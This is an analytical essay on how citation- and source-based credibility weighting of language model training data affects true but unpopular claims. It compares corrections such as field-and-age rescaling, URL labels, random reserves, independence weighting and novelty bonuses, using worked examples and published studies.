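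Research on replication gives a rough idea of realistic ratios. Dougherty and Horne's estimate for psychology implies that a tenfold increase in citations multiplies the odds that a finding replicates by about 1.2, and the true figure could be below 1. Software that reads the paper did better in one round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge. About half of all the claims replicated, but 78% of those the software rated in its top fifth did, which implies odds about 3.5 times as high. The example's ratio of 2 lies between these figures. But both figures describe ordinary published findings, and a filter could do much better at separating journal articles from quack cures or much worse at recognising a correct challenge to a whole field.

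The other important input is the base rate, the share of heterodox claims that are true before any filtering. The 2% in the example is a guess. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber et al., 2015) offers a possible proxy, which is higher. Researchers bet on whether published psychology findings would replicate, and Dreber and colleagues used the market prices to estimate the chance that each hypothesis was true before anyone had tested it. The median estimate was 9%.

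| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct novelties before filtering | 20 | 90 |
| Correct novelties lost | 16 | 72 |
| Overall accuracy before and after | 81.2%, 89.0% | 81.9%, 89.1% |
| True share of surviving heterodox claims | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| False heterodox claims removed for each true one lost | 55 | 11 |

The 9% figure is a weak proxy. It describes hypotheses that psychologists thought worth testing, most of which probably did not contradict any established view, and it relies on the bettors' judgement. It also leaves out the evidence from the original study. The right odds for a particular claim can be much higher, as they were for Marshall and Warren, who had biopsies and cultures, or much lower, as they are for a new formula for the fine-structure constant.

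The last row shows how many false claims filtering removes for each correct new claim it removes. At a base rate of 2%, filtering heterodox claims does net harm only if losing one correct new claim is worse than keeping 55 false ones. For most subjects it probably isn't, since a false claim about a cancer cure can kill someone. But some correct new claims may matter far more than others, and counting claims weights them all equally. The discovery that a bacterium causes most ulcers was worth more than thousands of trivial corrections.

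### How the weight formula changes the loss

A developer who weights papers instead of removing them has to choose how fast the weight rises with citations. In the simplest formula, the weight is the number of citations plus one, so that an uncited paper still counts. A paper with 300 citations then gets about 75 times the weight of a paper with 3 (301/4). Using the square root or the logarithm of that sum instead reduces the gap.

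| Weight of a paper with $c$ citations | 300 citations compared with 30 | 300 compared with 3 | 300 compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c + 1$ | 9.7 times | 75 times | 301 times |
| $\sqrt{c+1}$ | 3.1 times | 8.7 times | 17 times |
| $\ln(c+1)$ | 1.7 times | 4.1 times | The uncited paper gets no weight |
| $1 + \ln(c+1)$ | 1.5 times | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |

Suppose a field has one paper with 300 citations and 99 papers with 3 citations each. The famous paper gets 43% of the total weight under the first formula, 8% under the square root and 4% under the plain logarithm. With equal weights it would get 1%.

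The plain logarithm is the gentlest of the first three formulas for papers with at least one citation. But it gives uncited papers a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and so removes them from the training data, including new papers that nobody has cited yet. Adding 1 outside the logarithm gives these papers a weight of 1 instead.

The fitness model of citation also gives a reason to use logarithms. A paper's fitness is how readily it attracts citations, and solving the model's formula for it gives $\ln(1 + c/30)$, where $c$ is the paper's lifetime citation total. By this measure, a paper with 300 lifetime citations has about 25 times the fitness of one with 3, so even this correction leaves a wide gap.

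### Typical and extreme cases

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that moderately novel papers take about nine years to show a citation advantage. Kedrick and colleagues' figures imply that weighting papers in proportion to their citations after five years would underrate those that link concepts nobody had directly connected, called gap-openers, by nearly 30%. It would underrate papers with other new pairings by about 7%. Formulas in which weight rises less steeply with citations reduce these shortfalls.

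The table assumes that a comparable paper has 20 citations after five years and 40 after twenty, and that a paper's twenty-year count gives the weight it deserves. The two extreme cases are a paper with 3 citations now that deserves the weight of one with 300, and Romans's long-neglected supergravity paper, which went from no citations to 64.

| How far the weight falls short | $c+1$ | $\sqrt{c+1}$ | $\ln(c+1)$ |
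|---|---|---|---|
| Other new pairing | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Gap-opener | 28% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 citations now, deserves 300 | 99% | 88% | 76% |
| Romans's paper before its first citation | 98% | 88% | 100% |

Citation weighting removes between 2% and 28% of a typical novel paper's weight, and the choice of formula changes that loss about threefold. Every formula in the table removes at least three-quarters of the weight of papers that specialists overlook for a decade or more. These cases are rare. About 1 in 150 highly cited medical papers started with five years of near-neglect, and most of those would lose less weight than the extreme cases here.

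For a typical new claim, being outnumbered matters more than having a smaller weight. Suppose that a correct new claim appears in 5% of the documents on a question, that these documents deserve the same weight as the others, and that a model learns each view in proportion to its total weight. With equal weights, the model would give the claim a 5% share. The shortfalls for a gap-opener would reduce that to between 3.7% and 4.6%. Having 3 citations instead of 300 would reduce it to 1.3% with the logarithm and 0.07% with the simplest formula. To raise the share to 50%, a developer would have to give the claim's documents 19 times the weight of the others. Removing citation weighting would therefore do little for a typical new claim while most of the text on the question still supports the old view.

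Only the citation histories in these calculations are measured. The sizes of the two groups of claims, the share of each that is true, the rates at which the filter keeps them, and the typical citation counts of 20 and 40 are guesses. Nobody has shown that models learn disputed claims in proportion to their weight. The table also uses novel papers as a stand-in for heterodox claims, though specialists may resist a claim that contradicts them for longer than they ignore an unusual combination of ideas.

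Of the guesses about the filter, the base rate affects the result most. When it was raised from 2% to 9%, the filter removed 11 false claims for every true heterodox claim it removed, down from 55. Reducing the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1, by keeping only 10% of the true heterodox claims, would lower that number only from 55 to 49.

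## Which corrections help?

Naming a document's source during training has the best experimental support of any correction, because several groups have trained matched models with and without it. None of these experiments measured whether the correction protects claims that are true but new or unpopular. Comparing papers only with others of the same age and field takes little effort and removes a known bias, but nobody appears to have tried it in training. Several corrections are also easy to exploit.

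### Comparing papers of the same age and field

Old papers have had longer to collect citations, so a raw citation score favours them whatever their merit. A developer can repair the signal by scoring each paper against its contemporaries. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, did this for PageRank, with citations in place of links. They put all papers in order of publication and compared each one with the roughly 1,000 papers around it:

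$$R_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the PageRank of paper $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of PageRank among papers published around the same time. The scores in the table are invented.

| Paper | PageRank | Average for its age | Standard deviation | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known old paper | 120 | 100 | 40 | 0.5 |
| New paper that specialists have noticed | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
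| New paper that nobody has cited | 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.75 |

The old paper has ten times the PageRank of the new paper that specialists have noticed, but it stands out less from its contemporaries. The uncited paper still ranks last after rescaling.

Mariani and colleagues tested the rescaled score on 449,935 physics papers, including 87 that journal editors had chosen as milestones. Under plain PageRank, the oldest 2.5% of papers had 4.6 times their proportional share of places in the top 1%, and the newest 2.5% had none. Rescaling reduced the differences between age groups to about what chance would produce. The rescaled score ranked milestones much higher than PageRank did in the first years after publication, and the gap took 15 to 18 years to close. It also outperformed citation counts at every age, even when they were rescaled in the same way. With rescaling, a 2000 paper on a perfect lens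 rose from 281st place to 12th, while Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper fell from 7th to 130th.

The editors chose papers with hindsight, for their lasting importance. Their list can show that the score identifies important work sooner, but not that it ranks true claims above false ones.

Fields also differ in how much they cite. A common remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* (Vaccario, Medo and colleagues, 2017) tested that remedy on 18.2 million papers in 19 fields and found that it left a good deal of bias. When the researchers compared each paper's PageRank score only with those of papers in the same field and of similar age, the resulting ranking was about three times less biased than the best existing one. It still tended to overrate recent papers in almost every field.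 They did not test whether the new ranking was better at finding good papers.

A developer could make the same adjustment to link scores for websites, but would have to check whether the scores favour older or newer sites. According to *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017), PageRank can favour either old or recent members of a network.

"Unbiased" here means that every age group and every field gets the same share of top places. That is a reasonable starting point for physics and chemistry, but it would also give a share to a field with no sound results. The adjustment also does not help a dissenter whom everyone in the field ignores. Mariani and colleagues expect their score to underrate "sleeping beauties" (papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited) and to overrate new papers whose burst of citations soon stops.

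Rescaling also makes new papers' scores easier to inflate. If eight extra citations from friends added 8 to a paper's score in the table, they would raise the new paper's rescaled score by 2 and the old paper's by only 0.2.

### Waiting longer and counting outside citations

Early citations underrate unusual work, even among papers of the same age. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that the citation advantage of moderately novel papers takes about nine years to appear, so a developer could wait that long before trusting a citation count. Newer papers, which make up a large share of a growing literature, would need some other weight until then.

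One option is to start every paper at the average for its field and age and move gradually to its own count. For a paper of age $t$ years, up to nine, the weight would be

$$w = \frac{t}{9}\,c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{9}\right)\bar{c}$$

where $c$ is the paper's citation count and $\bar{c}$ is the average for its field and age. A three-year-old paper with 3 citations, in a field where the average is 9, would get a weight of 7 instead of 3. The formula is as generous to bad new papers as to good ones. It also comes too late for work like Romans's supergravity paper, which had no citations after ten years.

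Giving more weight to citations from other fields may reveal neglected work sooner, since highly novel papers and most "sleeping beauties" (papers ignored for years before being widely cited) owed their success mainly to researchers in other fields. If each outside citation counted double, a paper with 12 citations, 8 of them from other fields, would score the same as a paper with 20 citations, all from its own field.

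This evidence comes entirely from citation records, and it concerns knowledge that insiders had no use for, which is a different problem from claims they reject. A cardiologist who shows that a popular heart drug doesn't work will be cited mostly by other cardiologists, if at all, so credit for outside citations would favour a useful statistical method over an unwelcome trial. Authors could also exploit the rule by trading citations with friends in another department, which would take less time than gaming a nine-year window.

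### Setting aside room for obscure sources

A developer can limit how much of the corpus the credibility signal controls, without changing the signal itself, by reserving part of the training budget for documents drawn at random from those the signal would reject. No claim is then certain to be excluded, and later models have some of the rejected material to learn from if opinion changes.

The even mix of central and peripheral websites comes closest to a direct test, but its gain over random selection was too uncertain to rely on. Mohri and colleagues provide better evidence that obscure text does little harm. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, each keeping between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the whole sample after enough passes through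 it. These larger models even learned something from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

Mohri and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from training runs of several sizes, that a model trained on a full 240-trillion-token crawl could outperform one trained on a filtered version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 26,000 times the computation Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so most developers still have good reason to filter. The researchers also judged the models mainly by how well they predicted three collections of ordinary and educational text. A model could do well on that test even if it had absorbed false claims from the unfiltered pages.

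A random reserve doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones either. In the earlier worked example, the filter rejected 1,348 claims, including 16 that were heterodox and true and 882 that were heterodox and false. Restoring a random tenth of the rejected claims would bring back, on average, between one and two of the true heterodox claims and about 88 of the false ones. The filter removed heterodox claims in the same ratio, about 55 false to 1 true, so the reserve only weakens the filter. It is worth having if it is small and a few correct new claims are valuable enough to justify the errors.

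Spammers would benefit most from a reserve without limits, since anyone can set up thousands of obscure sites. Capping the number of documents from each site, and from each group of sites with the same owner, would make the reserve more expensive to exploit.

### Labelling documents instead of removing them

Labelling documents with their source changes what a model learns from them without changing the corpus. Gao and colleagues tested web addresses as labels on models with 1.6 billion parameters. After 160 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for the model trained without them. The model without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The labels had to be left out near the end of training, because a model trained with addresses throughout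 scored only 50.3% when the test questions came without them.

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. If scores vary between runs as much as they did for some corpora in *DataDecide*, a one-point gain over ten tests is only about one standard deviation. But the gain appeared at four model sizes and on three corpora, and other researchers have reproduced it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues averaged three runs and again found a one-point gain.

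The labels probably work by showing which documents came from the same source, not which sources are reputable. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score was the same. The model could learn what each source was like from that grouping, so a developer wouldn't have to rank sources.

The trained model associates each source with a kind of text. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of common-sense questions, without giving worked examples. The model answered 60.9% of the questions correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. So a model can have learned a claim but state it only when the prompt suggests the right kind of source.

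#### Labels that carry a quality score

Quality labels have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from quality scores rounded to whole numbers. The rounded scores had only three levels, because the corpus no longer contained its worst documents. Fan and colleagues used the same scores in steps of 0.1 and found a gain of 0.6 points, but combining the scores with URLs brought no lasting improvement. They think labels have to be fine-grained to help.

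Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, got a much larger effect with only five levels. A language model graded each document, and the researchers put a label from "low" to "high" in front of the text, but only for the mathematics and code in their corpus. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start averaged 48.7%, against 43.1% without labels. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming. The score on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, rose only from 40.4% to 42.7%. In a related experiment, a labelled model did about as well as an unlabelled one when the prompt carried no label, so the benefit came from asking for high-quality text.

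A grader's scores would be a poor way to mark which claims are true. In one example, the grader noted that a geometry lesson's facts were accurate but gave it 3 out of 5 for "fact density / accuracy" because it stated common knowledge. Authors could also learn to write in the style that such a grader scores highly. A web address is harder to fake, because an author who wants a better one has to get published on a better site.

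#### What a label does to a lone correct claim

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how labels affect the storage of facts. They trained models on invented biographies so that they could calculate how much each model had learned. One-eighth of the text was useful, and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, made up of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in the training text. The junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of each useful biography, the loss was only a factor of 2, even though the models were given no explanation of the token. Longer training also helped. With 1,000 exposures to each useful fact and no token, the loss was a factor of 1.3, which fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that enough training makes poor text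 less harmful.

The result is encouraging for established facts and less so for new ones. The useful biographies differed from the junk only in how often their facts appeared. A model that learns to favour a source because its facts recur may give little weight to a source whose facts appear only once, as a correct new claim does at first.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a related effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on tagged definitions of whom each alias meant. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the other training data, while those with another tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all of them correct, under both tags. When it answered questions, the model used the new definitions with the reliable tag more. The difference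 was small but grew with model size.

The model would therefore rely less on a source with a bad record, even when that source was right. This is sensible on average, but it means a correct, unpopular claim on a disreputable site can get lost. A new source might do better. In a more direct test of the aliases, the model did best with definitions under a tag it had never seen, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

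Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text that is too short for it to infer the label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* describes models trained on sentences from artificial grammars, in which the label revealed some of the rules. Given the first 5 symbols of an unlabelled sentence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and one trained with fairly detailed labels did so 7% of the time. Given 25 symbols, the model trained with labels did slightly better than the other, with 88% against 82%. This problem could affect chatbots, since people often ask them short questions, but real language offers many more clues than these grammars.

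A model may learn its sources' track records correctly and still not use them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* cites work that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to act on a correct judgement. Instructions to a trained model only partly fix the failure to act, as the attempts to make models ignore prestige showed.

### Counting separate lines of evidence

Established views gain weight from repetition, so a developer could count how many separate groups support a claim instead of how many documents do. If the errors in $n$ documents have an average correlation of $\rho$, the documents are worth about

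$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten papers from one laboratory with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent papers. Three papers from unconnected groups, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth 2.5.

Danchev and colleagues' check of drug and gene claims supports the principle, since agreement was most informative when it came from separate groups. Nearly all developers already apply the principle crudely by removing duplicate pages. Applying it fully requires an estimate of $\rho$, and shared authors reveal only some of the connections, since authors who don't know each other may still rely on the same faulty method or have asked the same chatbot.

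Giving less weight to sources that aren't independent reduces an established claim's lead but adds no support for a new claim. If nine papers from one group support the old view and one paper supports the new one, the correction moves the ratio from 9:1 toward 1:1. But if nine separate groups have made the same mistake, the new claim gains almost nothing. Exploiting the rule requires making copies look independent, which is easy with invented websites and harder with laboratories that have real staff and equipment.

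### Checking the claim itself

All the corrections so far adjust for attention. A developer could also try to estimate whether each claim is true, which would distinguish the claim about the bacterium from the one about laetrile. Formal proof checkers do this for mathematics. Replication is the closest equivalent in the experimental sciences, but it covers only a few hundred claims. Software that predicts whether findings will replicate is still less accurate than specialists.

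*Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google, is the best-known attempt to do this for the whole web. The researchers used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. They modelled the software's reading mistakes separately so that these would not lower a site's rating. The ratings were only weakly related to popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

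In a simplified version of the method, the support for an answer $v$ is a product over the sites that give it:

$$\text{support}(v) = \prod_{s \,:\, s \text{ gives } v} \frac{n A_s}{1 - A_s}$$

$A_s$ is the estimated accuracy of site $s$, and $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. When $n$ is larger, two sites are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by accident, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

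Suppose four medical sites each make ten claims. They agree on nine, but three say stress is the main cause of ulcers and one says a bacterium is. With an initial accuracy of 0.8 for every site and $n$ = 10, each site multiplies the odds of its answer by 40. The odds in favour of stress are therefore 40³ to 40, or 1,600 to 1.

The method then updates each site's accuracy rating. The three that agree appear to be right about everything, and the fourth appears to be right about nine facts out of ten. If the method caps accuracy at 0.99, the next round gives odds of 990³ to 90, or about 11 million to 1, in favor of the three sites' answer. The odds rose without any new evidence, because the sites' agreement raised their ratings and the higher ratings then gave their agreement more weight.

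The formula assumes that sites make their mistakes independently, which is false when many sites share an established error. The dissenting site still does better than it would if sites were rated by counting links. It keeps a rating of 0.9, so a developer who weighted whole sites would hardly penalise it. But if it wrote only about the cause of ulcers, its rating would fall almost to zero.

Outside evidence can break the circularity. If a clinical trial settled the ulcer question and the developer treated that answer as known, the estimated accuracy of the three conventional sites would fall and that of the fourth would rise. A few hundred such answers might improve the ratings of many sites, but nobody appears to have tested this on a training corpus. The ratings are also easy to manipulate. A site can copy 99 undisputed facts from an encyclopaedia and add one lie, and its estimated accuracy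 will still be about 99%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong while a better-informed minority knows it. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find such cases without knowing who the experts are. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

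Suppose that 100 doctors had voted on the cause of ulcers a few years after Marshall and Warren's discovery, as follows.

| Doctor's own answer | Number of doctors | Share they expect to answer "a bacterium" |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and acid | 70 | 5% |
| A bacterium | 30 | 15% |

The average prediction for "a bacterium" is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15%, or 8%. It actually got 30% of the vote, so the method selects it as the surprisingly popular answer, even though 70% voted for the other one.

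The rule works because both groups underestimate support for the new answer. Doctors who have seen the new evidence also know the old view and realise that most colleagues still hold it. Those who haven't seen the evidence expect nearly everyone to agree with them. In tests on American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

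The rule can go wrong when a minority is very small. Suppose that 3 of 100 doctors believe that laetrile cures cancer and expect 20% of the others to agree. If the other 97 expect 5% support, the average prediction is about 5.5%, which is above the actual 3%, so the rule correctly rejects laetrile. If the 97 have hardly heard of laetrile and expect 1%, the average falls to about 1.6%, and the rule picks laetrile. The supporters of the bacterium were also a tiny minority in 1984, so the rule would have had the same weakness in their case.

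Dishonest predictions can decide the result. If five doctors believed in laetrile and the other 95 expected 5% support, the believers would lose if they honestly predicted 20%. If they predicted zero instead, the average prediction would fall to 4.75%, just below their actual 5% support, and they would win.

Documents also rarely contain the predictions the rule needs. An author may write "contrary to what most doctors believe", but most authors don't estimate how many colleagues agree with them. A developer could survey specialists about a few hundred important disputes and use the results to weight the documents on each side, but this would help only with disputes the developer thought to include.

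### Extra weight for novelty

If ordinary credibility signals underrate new ideas, a developer could add a bonus for novelty. The bonus would adjust the signal directly and could apply from the day a paper appears, but novelty is hard to measure.

*A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) examined 37 publications and found no generally recognised measure that works across disciplines, apart from peer review. Some methods detect new pairs of journals in the reference list, and others detect new terms or new combinations of research questions and methods. All of them compare a paper with a particular collection of earlier work, and no collection covers everything, so an idea that is old in economics can look new in biology.

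Language models could read the papers instead. In *NoveltyScope*, Tian and Liang (2026) built a system that retrieves related work, compares it with a paper's main claims, and has several AI roles debate a score from 1 to 5. They tested it against scores derived from expert reviews of 50 papers, ten at each level. Its average error was between 1.16 and 1.48 points, depending on the model and the number of roles.

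Those errors are large for a five-point scale. With ten papers at each level, someone who answered 3 every time would be wrong by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.2. Only the best version did better, and with just 50 papers, its lead could easily be due to chance. Simpler software that scored papers by their similarity to earlier work had an error of 1.68, slightly worse than the 1.6 expected from random guessing. Tian and Liang used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model, and current models might do better. The expert scores are also uncertain, because reviewers often disagree about novelty.

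Even with a perfect measure of which claims are heterodox, the bonus would reward them whether or not they were true. In the earlier worked example, doubling the weight of every heterodox claim would double the influence of 20 true claims and 980 false ones. The bonus makes more sense combined with a check on the evidence, so that it applies only to new claims supported by real data.

It is also the easiest correction to exploit. Under the measure that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan used, an author could raise a paper's score by citing one irrelevant article in a journal from a distant field.

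### How well tested each correction is

The table sorts the corrections by how closely their evidence relates to language model training. Each correction in the first group has been part of a training experiment, but the benefit was in general test scores.

| Evidence | Correction | Main finding | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in model training | Web address as a label | Same scores with a third less data | Fairly hard, since it takes access to a trusted site |
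| | Quality score as a label | Mixed, with large gains in mathematics and code | Easy, by imitating the preferred style |
| | Room for obscure sources | Uncertain gain, but little harm to large models trained for long enough | Easy, unless each owner's share is capped |
| Tested only on citation data | Same age and field | Finds milestone papers years earlier | Easy for new papers |
| | Longer citation window | Shows the advantage of novel papers | Fairly hard |
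| Tested on other data, but not in training | Separate lines of evidence | Claims with independent support replicate more often | Easy with websites, harder with laboratories |
| | Forecasts of replication | Better than guessing, worse than specialists | Possible through writing style |
| | *Knowledge-Based Trust* | Gives popular gossip sites low ratings | Easy, by copying undisputed facts |
| | Surprisingly popular answer | About 21% fewer errors than a majority vote | Easy for a group that coordinates its predictions |
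| Only proposed | Extra credit for outside citations | Novel papers do better in other fields than in their own | Fairly easy, by trading citations |
| | Bonus for novelty | Current measures are close to guessing or cover only one kind of novelty | Very easy |
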